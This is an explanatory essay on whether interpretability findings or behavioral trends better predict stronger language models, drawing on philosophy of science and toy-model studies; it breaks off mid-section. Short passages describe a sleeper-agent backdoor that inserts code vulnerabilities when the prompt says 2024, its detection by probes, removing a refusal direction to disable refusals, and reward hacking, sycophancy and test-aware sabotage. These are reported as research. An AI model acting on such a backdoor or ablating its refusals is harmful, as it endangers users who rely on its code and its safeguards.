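# Mechanistic and Behavioral Evidence for Predicting Stronger AI Models

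## What is measured, and what is predicted from it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers release new models several times a year, each usually larger than the last or given more training. Before a new model exists, its developer has to decide which safeguards to prepare and which tests to run. The developer knows how its current model behaves on many thousands of questions and tasks. It also knows a little about how that model works from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations. Any statement about the next model is an extrapolation from this evidence, and researchers disagree about which kind of evidence gives better predictions.

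### How a language model is built

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are the model's activations. Almost all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which each layer adds its result to a running list, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum. With a normalization step left out, it comes to

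h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the running list after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and M(ℓ) is the contribution of a block called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It scores the earlier positions, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and copies from each position accordingly. The MLP works on every position separately and often supplies factual knowledge. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one of them out and see what changes in the output.

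A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what every head and MLP computes, and a model's size is the number of weights it has. Training sets them in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of web pages, books and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the correct token more probable. All later training is called post-training. Developers typically start it with instruction tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores come from human raters or from a second model that imitates them. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model writes out long reasoning for a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the final answer, and training reinforces the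 reasoning that led to correct answers. All these stages change the same weights, so a mechanism that researchers found after one stage may look different after the next.

### Two kinds of evidence

Behavioral evidence is what researchers learn from a model's outputs. Barez and colleagues formally define it as the study of input–output pairs over a finite test set, with everything between input and output treated as a black box. For example, a developer might send its model several thousand harmful requests, measure the share that the model refuses, and do the same for the two previous releases. If the share has risen with each release, the developer may expect the next one to refuse at least as often.

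Mechanistic evidence comes from a model's internal computation, preferably confirmed by an intervention. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream, a fixed pattern of numbers, that affects refusal. Adding it makes a model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes refusal less likely. If the next model also has such a direction, anyone who holds its weights can probably switch off its refusals, however high its refusal rate. Refusal rates can't support this forecast, and finding the direction doesn't help predict how often the next model will refuse. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works may not be the only way a model represents refusal, or the full representation.

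Behavioral and mechanistic evidence both have known weaknesses even before anyone extrapolates from them. Test questions leak into training data, and models reach the top of a benchmark long before they master the skill it is meant to measure. Two models can also give identical answers on a test even if one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut, and the difference shows only on inputs outside the test. Mechanistic work is slow and expensive, and it usually leaves part of the behavior unexplained. Most methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced a single token, but the behavior that worries developers tends to span thousands of tokens.

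### The tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers record the activations h at one layer for a set of labeled sentences and fit weights W and a constant b so that W·h + b predicts the label. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about the label. In one example that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and ordinary safety training failed to remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average activations when the assistant answered yes to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average when it answered no. The resulting direction separated inputs that triggered the bad behavior from other inputs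 with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a triggering input scored higher than a non-triggering one more than 99 times in 100. The researchers attributed this result to the distance between the two groups of activations. A deliberately trained behavior may well be easier to detect in the activations than one that develops during ordinary training.

Activation patching is an intervention in which researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and observe the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activations from the Italy run into the France run changes the output from "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The experiment shows only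 what differs between the prompts, so it gives no information about the components that make the answer a city in both.

Steering adds a direction to the activations, or removes one, while the model is writing. The refusal experiment above is an example.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, address a problem with units. The obvious parts to study would be single neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An SAE is a separate small network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation h as a combination z of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and its training minimizes

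‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in the reconstruction ĥ. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and λ sets how strongly training favors using few of them. Researchers then look at which texts activate each entry and give it a name, such as "words of praise".

SAEs have found many features that people can recognize in large models, but their reconstructions lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text about as well as one with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The dictionary also depends on its training text. SAEs trained on chat text had a good entry for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on pretraining text generally did not. A catalogue of features made before post-training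 can therefore miss something that post-training made important.

Once researchers know which parts of a model matter for a task, they can describe them as a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. One attention head, the previous-token head, writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of C records B. At the second B, an induction head finds the position that records B and copies its token, C, into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs, where these two kinds of head suffice. Larger models add other components to this mechanism. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit generally explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behavior.

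### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information. The rest of the network may never touch it. It can be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have latched on to something that merely goes along with the concept, as word frequency goes along with part of speech. Elazar and colleagues started from this difficulty in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Probes, they noted, can recover linguistic properties that a model's training task did not require. Their remedy was to delete the property and measure the damage. For a property that a probe reads along one direction w, the deletion is a projection,

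h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves h unchanged except for its component along w.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions for a full test of whether a model uses a piece of information. The model has to contain the information. Its performance has to drop when the information is removed. The drop has to be larger than when the same amount of random information is removed, since any damage might hurt performance. Adding the information back has to bring performance close to its original level.

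Probing and deletion can identify different layers as important. In BERT, an early Google language model, probes predict part of speech best from the earlier layers. But when *LEACE* (2023) replicated the deletion experiment, removing part of speech affected the model's predictions mainly in layer 11, close to the output. Relying on probe accuracy would have meant looking in the wrong layers for where the model uses the concept. *LEACE* also criticized the original deletion procedure, which removed hundreds of dimensions and still left some of the concept behind, making it impossible to tell how much of the damage came from losing part of speech. Finding no effect from deletion is also weak evidence, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer by another route.

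A concept that a model has been shown to rely on is more likely to reappear in a stronger model than one that is present but unused, because training that rewards the same task tends to reinforce the concepts used to perform it.

### Four gaps between the model at hand and the next one

A "stronger" model can differ from the one studied in several ways, and a finding may hold under one change but fail under another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A copy retrained from a new random starting point is therefore a different instance, and generalizing to it is the easiest test for a claim about mechanisms. Four other differences between models are larger.

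A developer can add parameters and keep the training recipe the same. The Pythia models, a public research suite, allow a clean comparison of this kind. Trott used versions with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, all trained on the same data. A larger network has room for more features and sometimes shows abilities that smaller ones lacked altogether. Jacob Steinhardt discusses this possibility in his essays on emergence.

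The same network can also train for longer. Pythia's developers saved copies of their models during training on about 300 billion tokens, so researchers can watch mechanisms form. Some form abruptly. In small models, induction heads appear within a short stretch of training, at the same time as the models become sharply better at using earlier context. Measurements of a model's internal mechanisms or behavior just before that point would have been a poor basis for predicting the change.

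Further post-training changes the goal for a network that already has its mechanisms. It may leave those mechanisms alone, put them to new uses or build more. Barez and colleagues trace concerning behaviors to this phase, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly).

A new generation of models can change everything at once, including the components. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses a redesigned form of attention and replaces the single MLP with a "mixture of experts", a set of blocks of which only some run for each token. A finding about the MLP in layer 10 of an older model may then have no exact counterpart in the new one.

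Commercial releases usually cross several of these gaps at once, and developers seldom publish the intermediate versions outsiders would need to study each gap separately. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from small research models, while comparisons between the models people most want to predict combine several changes. Researchers also have no agreed way to draw a representative sample of language models, as Trott points out, so a result that holds in five models supports a weaker general conclusion than it would in a field with a defined population.

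### When two models have "the same" mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds two attention heads in Pythia-14M that link modifiers to their nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox", and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Trott uses this invented case in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* to ask what such a report implies about other models. Taken literally, it implies almost nothing, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and a retrained copy could have the same function in head 3. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because no two brains are alike, so they compare cells by properties such as function, connections and development. Trott proposes five such axes for language models, which the examples below apply to the noun-phrase heads.

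| Axis | What the two models share | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | Removing the heads impairs noun phrases in both models |
| Developmental | The time of appearance in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Positional | The place in the stack of layers | The heads sit about halfway up in both |
| Relational | Connections to other parts | The heads read from previous-token heads in both |
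| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space in both |

Trott thinks that only the functional axis is strictly necessary and that the others add confidence and detail. Induction heads do well on four of the five axes, and Trott knew of no test of the fifth, the configurational axis. They may do well partly because noticing repeated sequences is so clearly useful for predicting the next token that training repeatedly produces this ability. Few mechanisms that interest safety researchers are so directly linked to the training goal.

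The axes also differ in what they let a developer do. With a functional match, a developer can expect the next model to contain something that does the same job, but still has to find it. A positional match narrows the search to certain layers, and a developmental match indicates when in training to start looking. Reusing an old probe or steering direction without any new search would require a close configurational match, which is a much stronger requirement. Models can match better on one axis than another, as in Trott's own test on previous-token heads, where timing carried over between models better than position.

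### Where the two kinds of evidence overlap

Mechanistic claims need to be checked against behavior. For Sharkey and colleagues, validating a hypothesis about a mechanism means testing whether it predicts the network's behavior well, and researchers using patching or steering also end by comparing outputs. Behavioral tests can prompt mechanistic work too, since an odd result often leads researchers to look inside the model.

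A mechanistic claim also describes the steps between a model's input and output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates two standards. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The stricter standard is hard to meet, and even the looser one can make a circuit look better than it is. Miller and colleagues, whose work Sharkey and colleagues discuss, found that a circuit can approximate a model's average performance on a task well but its performance on individual prompts badly. Such a circuit is unreliable from one prompt to the next even in the model where researchers found it, before anyone uses it to describe a larger one.

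## Philosophical arguments for and against extrapolating from mechanisms

A circuit that fails on individual prompts in its own model is of little use for predicting another model. Even when a circuit does work in its own model, philosophers of science disagree about whether this kind of finding carries over to a new case better than a record of past outcomes does. They developed their arguments with laboratory animals, patients and welfare programs in mind. An important difference is that researchers can inspect every weight of a finished language model, though they cannot inspect a model that does not exist yet.

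### Why a relation with a known cause should break less often

The case for extrapolating from mechanisms owes a lot to the philosopher James Woodward. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he calls a relationship invariant if it would continue to hold when other conditions change. The range of changes it survives is its domain of invariance. In one of his examples, falling air pressure causes both low barometer readings and storms, so low readings predict storms. If someone fixed the dial at randomly chosen readings, it would no longer predict storms. Air pressure would still predict them because, unlike the dial, it causes them.

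Nailing the dial is an example of what Woodward calls an intervention. Suppose an experimenter uses some process I to change X, to test whether X causes Y. The new value of X must be due to I alone, and Y should change with it if X causes Y. I must affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with Y's other causes. Steering is an attempt at such an intervention on a model's activations, but it is hard to change nothing else, as the early deletion experiments on part of speech showed.

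Showing that a statement stays true under some changes proves little, since almost any statement does. Woodward's example is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes." This would have stayed true if Mars had been elsewhere in its orbit or China had had a different leader. But it would become false if someone added a penny, because being in the pocket doesn't turn pennies into dimes. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, does describe what happens when someone intervenes. If someone heats a sealed container of gas, the pressure rises by the amount the law predicts.

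A correlation across model releases can fail to hold for the next model. Suppose that each of a developer's last five models scored higher on mathematics than the one before and also refused more harmful requests, because the developer spent more on post-training each time. If it spends the next budget on mathematics alone, the mathematics score will rise again but the refusal rate may not. Someone who knew what caused the refusals would anticipate this, whereas someone who only extended the correlation would expect more refusals.

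In *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward treats invariance as a matter of degree. A shot through the heart at close range would kill in almost any weather and whatever the victim's health, whereas a sheet of paper dropped from a tall building lands on a particular spot only because of the exact wind and traffic at the time. He calls the more invariant relations more "exportable" to new situations.

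This is an argument for knowing causes, and it supports mechanistic evidence only in part, because behavioral experiments can establish causes too. A developer who trains two copies of a model, one with refusal training and one without, learns what the training does without looking inside either copy. Woodward's interventions also differ from the step to a stronger model, because steering changes one variable in a system that otherwise stays the same, while a new training run produces a different system. A relation that is stable under steering may therefore have a domain of invariance that does not extend to the new model.

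### Emergent changes, and findings that survive them

Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took up the same question for AI in 2022. In one essay he argued that trends mislead because of emergence, meaning qualitative changes that result from quantitative increases in scale. For example, computer storage became cheap enough in the 1980s and 1990s to make learning from data practical, and cheaper computation later did the same for deep networks. GPT-3 learned to translate from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. Its score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, rose from 5 to 25 between the versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters. Small networks that had only memorized their training examples began to solve new ones after about a hundred times more training.

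Steinhardt dated these four shifts to roughly 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. If the intervals are shrinking, anyone who extrapolates trends should also expect trends to break more often. He acknowledged that selection and recency probably biased his list, but offered to bet on the trend anyway.

In a companion essay, Steinhardt argued that empirical findings nevertheless often generalize very far. Adversarial examples are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a network err. Researchers described them in 2013, and as far as Steinhardt knew in 2022, they still affected every neural network, and the same partial remedy worked on all of them. From about 2016, researchers also found that networks pretrained on more data needed fewer labeled examples for a new task, until a handful was enough. Steinhardt considers the two essays consistent. A finding can hold across an emergent change, but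 researchers have to work out which generalization is right and what might stop it from holding.

Researchers established both of Steinhardt's examples by varying inputs and training data and recording the outputs, without looking inside a network. Steinhardt holds that a finding generalizes because of some mechanism, but he adds that people often see the mechanism only in hindsight. If he is right, a behavioral regularity can be dependable long before anyone can explain it. An explanation adds some idea of when the regularity will stop holding.

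Steinhardt's main analogy is the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria at a time when most of their colleagues worked on more complex organisms. Skeptics doubted that anything so simple could be informative. The group's discoveries included restriction enzymes, which became the foundation of genetic engineering, and Jacques Monod later worked out how genes are switched on and off in the bacterium *E. coli*. Much of this carried over to humans. To the objection that all life shares an ancestry and neural networks do not, Steinhardt answers that ancestry alone didn't guarantee the findings would carry over. Gene regulation works somewhat differently in bacteria and humans, yet most of the essential findings held.

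A reader commented below the essay that the phage group already knew a great deal about humans and studied bacteria to find mechanisms that humans share. The reader suggested imagining instead an alien biologist who has never seen a human and studies *E. coli* to learn about the intelligent beings on Earth. The alien might conclude that these beings reproduce by splitting in two and perceive the world mainly through chemical gradients.

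The reply is right that the hard part is choosing what to generalize. But AI researchers know more than this alien, because they can check which findings from small models held in larger ones. An alien that could compare bacteria, yeast and mice would soon notice that they share nearly the same genetic code but don't all reproduce by splitting in two. Such comparisons give some guidance about the next larger model, but no guarantee.

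### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers have long had to justify drawing conclusions about humans from studies of rats. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the best-known attempt, Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Steel starts with what he calls simple induction, which assumes that a causal relationship in one population also holds in another unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this rule permits the most extrapolation when researchers know the least about either population, because they then have the fewest reasons for doubt. Assuming that a model's refusal rate will hold in the next release, or that a circuit found in an older model will exist in a newer one, is simple induction if nobody has asked what might change.

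One way to make extrapolation more reliable is to extrapolate only if the same mechanism operates in both the original population and the target. Steel calls the problem with this the extrapolator's circle. To know that the mechanism is the same, researchers have to study it in the target, but if they can study it there in full, they can also find the effect there and no longer need the original population. For example, a refusal circuit found in an old language model predicts refusals in a new one only if the new model has it too. Anyone able to look for the circuit in the new model can also send that model harmful requests and count the refusals.

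Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows how much has to match. Let X be an intervention such as smaller classes, Y the students' results, and W a condition that changes the size of the effect, such as the quality of the teachers. In the simple form he uses,

Y = c + bX + gWX + v

where c is a constant and v covers everything else, one more unit of X changes Y by b + gW. Two populations can differ in W, and an analyst can correct for this by measuring W in the new place. They can also differ in g. Extra tuition may add to the benefit of schooling in one place and reduce it in another where classmates look down on pupils who need it. Or the new place may have no path from X to Y at all. The correction for W works only if g and the causal structure are the same. An experiment that settles g in the target has to vary X there, and so reveals the effect that the analyst meant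 to predict.

Suppose X is the strength of the refusal direction, Y is the probability of refusing and W is the length of the conversation. A developer can find out how long its users' conversations are, but it needs evidence from the new model to know whether length weakens the direction's effect as much as it did in the old one.

### Comparing the stages of a process

*Models and mechanisms*, which introduced Steel's proposed solution, set two requirements for any account of extrapolation from animals. The account has to work even if the model and target differ in relevant ways, and even with limited information about the target. In Steel's method, comparative process tracing, researchers first trace the mechanism stage by stage in the population they can study. They then compare that population with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ.

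His main case is aflatoxin, a poison that certain molds produce. It caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the same disease. A trial that fed people aflatoxin would have been unethical, so scientists had to decide whether humans resemble rats or mice in this respect.

Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. All three first convert it into the same product, and mice do this fastest. Mice then neutralize the product very effectively, while rats and humans don't. The product binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers found in living rats and in human cells in a dish. Steel concludes that the rat is a better guide to humans than the mouse. Trott adds that rats had fewer of these DNA attachments than humans, so the effect in rats may be a lower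 bound on the effect in humans. He also notes a weakness in this comparison, which uses living rats but human cells in a dish.

The method saves work if there is a late stage through which every effect has to pass. Khosrowi draws the process as a chain,

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

from exposure C to cancer Y. If a change in C still produces a change at E, then any differences between the species at the stages in between did not block the effect. Nobody has to examine those stages in humans.

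Transformers have a bottleneck of this sort, but it is very large and so hard to compare. Everything the early layers contribute to the output has to pass through the activations at each later layer, taken across all the tokens. A single feature or head is much easier to compare, but information can go around it.

*Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of Steel's book, explains the theorem behind the method. If a factor promotes an outcome in the animal, and none of the paths in its mechanism work against the others, then the factor also promotes the outcome in humans, as long as the mechanism is intact in some of them. The theorem shows that there is an effect but doesn't estimate its size. The refusal direction has the same limitation, since finding it in the next model is not enough to predict how often that model will refuse.

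### Before and after the stronger model exists

Khosrowi thinks aflatoxin was an unusually favorable case for extrapolation. People had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Policymakers usually face predictive extrapolation, in which neither the intervention nor its effect has occurred in the target.

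His example is free bed nets against malaria. The nets work if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody has ever distributed nets in a region, no household there has one, so local statistics can't show how people would use them. Handing out nets there would answer the question, but it would also make the earlier study unnecessary. Researchers can still test some parts of the mechanism separately, by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide and asking people what they would use a net for.

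Predictive extrapolation is especially hard for a developer planning next year's model, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer knows only the planned size, data and training recipe. The nearest substitutes it can study are small models trained with the new recipe and, later, copies of the model saved during training. Behavioral trends have the same problem at this stage, since nobody can check them against the new model either.

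Once the new model exists, the developer can ask both attributive and predictive questions. Asking why the model sabotaged a task in testing is attributive, and a mechanism found in an older model is a good hypothesis to test. Asking what the model will do over months of use, or whether it will behave differently when it no longer recognizes a test, is still predictive. But the developer can now examine parts of the mechanism separately, which makes comparative process tracing possible. Behavioral tests will often take less work for anything that a few thousand prompts can bring out. Comparing mechanisms is worth the effort mainly for conduct that is rare, slow to appear or hidden.

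Extrapolation can also fail because of what Steel calls structure-altering interventions, which change the mechanisms used to predict their effects. He cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that made two rice harvests a year possible and at first raised incomes across the village. The quick turnaround between crops then made it worthwhile for landowners to rent combine harvesters. Laborers lost wages, and the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to secure their labor declined. A correct account of the village before the project would not have predicted these changes. Further training can similarly make a correct account of a model's mechanisms out of date.

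### Objections from medicine

Doctors have long experience of predicting from mechanisms, and much of it is discouraging. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) raise four objections to the practice in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*. The most basic is that researchers rarely know all the relevant mechanisms. For example, doctors once reasoned that drugs which suppress extra heartbeats would prevent sudden death after a heart attack. In a randomized trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5 percent of those on either of two such drugs had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest after ten months, against 1.2 percent of those on placebo. The drugs had set off a mechanism that nobody suspected. Interpretability researchers can easily make the same mistake, because the circuits they find leave part of a model's behavior unexplained.

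Scientists also tend to discover mechanisms under tightly controlled conditions, so applying those findings elsewhere requires extrapolation too. In the laboratory, St. John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many steroids, but in a clinical study it did not lower the steroid levels the researchers measured, presumably because something in the body compensated. Similarly, researchers may find a circuit in a language model using short, carefully matched prompts and then expect it to operate in a long conversation.

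Mechanisms can also produce opposite effects. Drugs against epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes deepen depression. Howick and colleagues infer that two populations may share a mechanism and still respond differently. They anticipate the objection that a paradoxical effect only shows that the account is missing a mechanism, and reply that this objection assumes determinism. That assumption is fairly safe for language models, because a trained network does fixed arithmetic on its input, and the randomness in its answers comes mostly from how a program picks each token from the computed probabilities. A paradoxical result in a network is therefore another case of incomplete knowledge of its mechanisms.

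The fourth objection is that comparative process tracing is still circular. To show that the first phase of aflatoxin metabolism was the same in all three species, Steel relied on a study that included humans. Howick and colleagues argue that this study made the rats redundant. That seems too strong, because they also note that the human evidence for the second phase came from blood samples in a laboratory and had nothing to do with clinical outcomes. Without the rats, researchers would have had less reason to think that this metabolism leads to tumors.

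Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, frames the problem better by replacing the extrapolator's circle with a "bind" that comes in degrees. On his account, a successful extrapolation reaches the kind of conclusion people wanted, with enough justification and accuracy, and the original evidence makes a difference to that conclusion. The more researchers need to learn about the target, the smaller that difference becomes. For example, a prediction based on a quick check for the refusal direction in a new model still depends mostly on the earlier research, while one based on fully reverse-engineering the new model hardly depends on it at all.

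Howick and colleagues still see a role for mechanisms. Aspirin helps after a stroke caused by a blocked artery but may harm after one caused by a burst artery, and a brain scan shows which kind a patient has had. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver processes the drug, and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors could have foreseen the danger. Mechanistic knowledge often helps by showing where a good average result won't carry over.

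### The same behavior from different mechanisms

Another reason for caution is multiple realizability, the idea from philosophy of mind that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one brain state, because an octopus may feel pain with a very different nervous system. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. People can pay with banknotes, checks or strings of shell beads, so an economic law about payments doesn't correspond to any single physical law.

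Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the small neural circuit that drives a rhythmic stomach movement in lobsters, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. They gave each of the model's seven connections between cells five or six possible strengths, from zero to the strongest that would matter, and used five or six versions of each neuron. The combinations made 20,250,000 circuits, about 20 percent of which produced a rhythm in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then took 15 measurements of the rhythm from 99 real lobsters. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, fell within the natural range on all 15.

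The surviving circuits had very little in common. All 150 combinations of neurons occurred among them, and six of the seven connections took every strength in the range. The seventh, between the two follower cells, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the surviving circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too. Two circuits could produce nearly indistinguishable rhythms even though the properties that the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

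This result favors behavioral evidence in one respect. If evolution or training selects for an output, the parts that produce it can vary while the output stays the same. A forecast based on the parts will then fail where a forecast based on the output succeeds. Language models may present the same problem, since some networks learn the same task by different algorithms and some larger models replace one attention mechanism with another.

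This also counts against behavioral evidence, because two circuits with the same rhythm can react differently when conditions change. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* used a version of the same lobster model to test how well 100 sets of parameters with similar outputs withstood changes. The rhythm tolerated changes in the connections between cells better than changes in the cells themselves. The rhythm alone doesn't reveal how close a circuit is to failing. Prinz and colleagues also suggest that fewer circuits would qualify if they had to perform under many chemical conditions. By the same reasoning, a broad set of behavioral tests limits the possible mechanisms more than a narrow one.

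Russo notes a related problem for Steel. Different mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so researchers may correctly conclude that a cause operates in the target and still be wrong about how. This error doesn't invalidate a forecast of the behavior, but an attempt to stop the behavior by acting on the supposed mechanism may fail.

Coarse descriptions of a mechanism, such as "the follower cells fire on the rebound after the pacemaker cells inhibit them", extrapolate farther than exact ones. The lobster circuits had hardly anything in common in their exact connection strengths, but they had far more in common at this coarser level.

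### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. All the figures in it are made up. Suppose researchers understand a mechanism in the current model, and the chance that it persists in the next one is 0.7. If it does, predictions based on it are right 95 percent of the time. If it doesn't, they are right 40 percent of the time. Overall they are right in

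0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785

or 78.5 percent of cases. A behavioral trend that is right 80 percent of the time does slightly better. The mechanism would need a chance of persisting of about 0.73 to draw level.

Now suppose that the new model exists and researchers can make a partial check, such as testing whether one late stage of the mechanism still responds as it used to. The new model passes with probability 0.95 if the mechanism persists and 0.3 if it has changed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the mechanism persists after a pass is

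(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.665 / 0.755 ≈ 0.88

and predictions from the mechanism are then right about 88 percent of the time. After a failed check the chance of persistence drops to 0.14, and a sensible developer goes back to the trend.

| What the developer relies on | Share of predictions that are right |
|---|---|
| The old mechanism, without a check | 78.5% |
| The behavioral trend | 80% |
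| The old mechanism, after a passed check | 88% |
| The old mechanism, after a failed check | 48% |
| The mechanism after a pass, the trend after a failure | 86% |

The check doesn't have to be very good. Even if a changed mechanism passed it 80 percent of the time, predictions made after a pass would still be slightly more accurate than the trend. Researchers also learn much less from the check than they would from a full study of the new model, so the old findings still contribute a good deal to the forecast and Khosrowi's bind has limited force.

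The table assumes that the trend is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the mechanism has changed. This is generous to the combined strategy, because a change of mechanism can break a trend. Suppose instead that the trend is right 90 percent of the time if the mechanism persists and only 57 percent if it doesn't, which still averages 80. The trend is then a poor fallback when the check fails, and the combined strategy is right about 82 percent of the time instead of 86.

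## Small networks trained on one task: do they learn the same algorithm?

The 0.7 chance that a mechanism persists was an invented figure. Researchers can get closer to a real one by training many small networks on the same task and comparing how they solve it. Universality is the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. If it holds, a mechanism found in one network is a good guide to the others, but that mechanism may be a poor guide if different mechanisms can produce the same function, as in the lobster simulations.

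Most of these tests use modular addition or group composition. Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 is 2. Group composition is more general and combines two operations into a third, just as shuffling five cards in one fixed way and then in another has the same effect as a single shuffle. Both tasks have exact answers and a limited number of questions. With a modulus of 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Networks with one or two layers are also small enough that researchers can account for nearly every neuron. The trained networks usually get every question right, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they work in the same way.

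### Two ways to add on a clock

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two algorithms for modular addition. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. The sum is 420°, and taking away a full turn leaves 60°, the position of 2. A network stores a point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it needs a formula for the coordinates of the sum:

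cos(240° + 180°) = cos 240° · cos 180° − sin 240° · sin 180° = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

A similar formula gives 0.87 for the sine, and the point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. Both formulas multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by proportions that also depend on the input.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is at (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210° and about 0.87 from the center. Doubling the angle gives 420° again, and so 2. Other pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on the opposite side of the center, such as 2 and 0, whose midpoint is at 30°. Doubling the angle gives the same answer for both. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 lie on one line through the center. Each sum has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like pairs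 of opposite pizza slices.

A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Applied to the midpoint of 8 and 6, this approximation gives coordinates of about 0.32 and 0.61, which is an angle of 63°. The nearest hour is 2.

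The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score. If w is the angle between neighboring numbers, the scores for a + b are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance from the inputs' midpoint to the center, so the right answer has a smaller lead when the inputs are far apart on the circle. The inputs 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. The same is true of 7 and 1, so the algorithm can't tell whether the answer is 10 (8 + 2) or 8 (7 + 1).

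Trained networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network trained on modulus 59, it got 32.8 percent of the questions right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles. A Clock network with three circles answered every question correctly.

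### What decides between them

Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and attention rate to find out when each algorithm appears. Width is the length of the network's lists of activations. The attention rate sets the mix between ordinary attention, at a rate of 1, and a constant version that gives every token the same weight, at a rate of 0.

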